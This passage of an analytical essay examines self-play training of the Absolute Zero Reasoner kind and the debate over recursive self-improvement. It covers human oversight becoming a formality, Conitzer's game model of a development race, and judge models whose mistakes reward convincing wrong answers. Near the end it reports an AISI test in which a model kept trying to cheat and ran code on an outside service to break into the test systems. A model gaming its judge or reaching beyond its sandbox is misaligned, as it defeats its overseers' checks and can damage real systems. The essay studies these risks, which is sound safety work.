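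As a compromise, developers could freeze the proposer and have a simple program select from its puzzles. AZR already attempts each puzzle eight times, so the program could keep those the solver gets right one to seven times. Difficulty would then adapt to the solver without rewarding the proposer. The program would discard more puzzles as the solver improved, but developers would notice and could decide how to respond.

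### Should people go on setting the tasks?

Zhao and colleagues would probably see such limits as temporary. They argue that relying only on human-designed tasks could hold back systems that surpass human intelligence. They want models to explore both which tasks are worth learning from and how to solve them. They also prefer automatic rewards to supervision by a weaker teacher, because a program can check an answer the teacher could not have found.

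This argument is reasonable for answers but less convincing for tasks. People can set problems that nobody knows how to solve, as mathematicians often do. Human-set tasks would become a limit only if people could no longer think of useful problems, or could not produce enough of them. The one-example results suggest that the number of tasks isn't the main constraint on models of this size, but they are little evidence about much stronger models.

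Others accept open-ended learning but want safety to be part of it. alapmi raised the possibility of building constraints into the proposer so that it would stay open to correction. The self-play method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues already trains for safety, but it depends on human-supplied prompts and a judge that can recognise harm. An open-ended system would also need some outside standard like this, which would have to keep up with the new tasks.

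The argument intensified in 2026, when it turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, notes that AI companies don't agree on a definition. Some count any AI help in improving models, while others mean a process with no human involvement. Anthropic said its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision.

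Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, told the AP that pursuing the fully autonomous version was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was less alarmed. He said that developers have used older models to help build newer ones for years, and that earlier attempts to have models train other models brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

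Sceptics also question the evidence for faster progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the evaluator METR to assess Anthropic's acceleration shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) roughly calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be growing.

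AZR performs only a small part of AI self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists training on self-generated data and conducting AI research as separate ways for AI to take part in its own improvement. AZR does only the first. Still, people who let a model choose its training tasks give up a decision that a research team would normally make.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that anyone yet has a clear way to think about where the full process would lead. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining different outcomes: a stronger version of today's AI, an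 AI that runs factories and robots, or an AI whose thinking people could not follow at all.

Two of Conitzer's points also apply to curricula. First, human approval can become a formality. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple risk score when deciding on bail, people will find it hard to overrule a highly capable AI's claim that its next step is safe. Someone who approves batches of puzzles after reading the model's own summary of them is in much the same position. Second, if people hand alignment research over to AI, building the system that takes over is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without fully understanding what is coming. Monitors built from AI models raise a smaller version of this problem.

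Conitzer also analyses the race between developers as a two-player game. Each player gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and each start causes expected damage r to both players.

| Expected damage r | If the damage from two starts adds up |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both are better off than if neither had |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both are worse off (a Prisoner's Dilemma) |
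| Above 1 | Neither has a reason to start |

The result changes if one start would already do all the damage that two could. When r is above 1, neither player would start alone, but if one does, the other may as well join in. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours lighting candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both can light them out of habit, although neither would if living there alone. The players mainly need to coordinate, because neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

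The stakes in AZR are far lower, but a company could face a similar choice about its curriculum. Leaving the proposer untrained reduced AZR's gains by about a fifth, and a company might not accept that loss if it expected its competitors to train their proposers.

### When a model judges success

Zhao and colleagues name the web, simulated worlds and the real world as possible future sources of feedback. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios that the real world is "way messier" than a game. A program can easily check whether a chess move is legal, but checking whether an agent has answered a customer's complaint well is much harder, so a developer might use another model to judge.

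If the judge makes mistakes, AZR's training would favour tasks on which the judge is unreliable. Suppose a task is impossible, but the judge wrongly accepts one attempt in four because the result looks convincing. With a perfect check, the solver would never succeed and the proposer would earn nothing. With this judge, the proposer earns about 0.65 on average, close to the highest average possible, and the solver earns its reward for wrong results that look convincing.

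Most of the other safeguards would weaken too. AZR runs each program twice to see whether the answer changes, but an agent can't send the same email twice to check the result, and websites change between visits. A filter would have to reject a harmful task before the agent attempted it, because the attempt could do damage. A person would also need much more than a minute to review a long series of clicks and messages.

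Staff at AISI accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. An AZR-style proposer would regularly write impossible tasks, because it can't know in advance what the solver can do. Developers who want to train this way on web or office work should start with copies of websites and dummy accounts, so that a persistent agent can't damage anything real.
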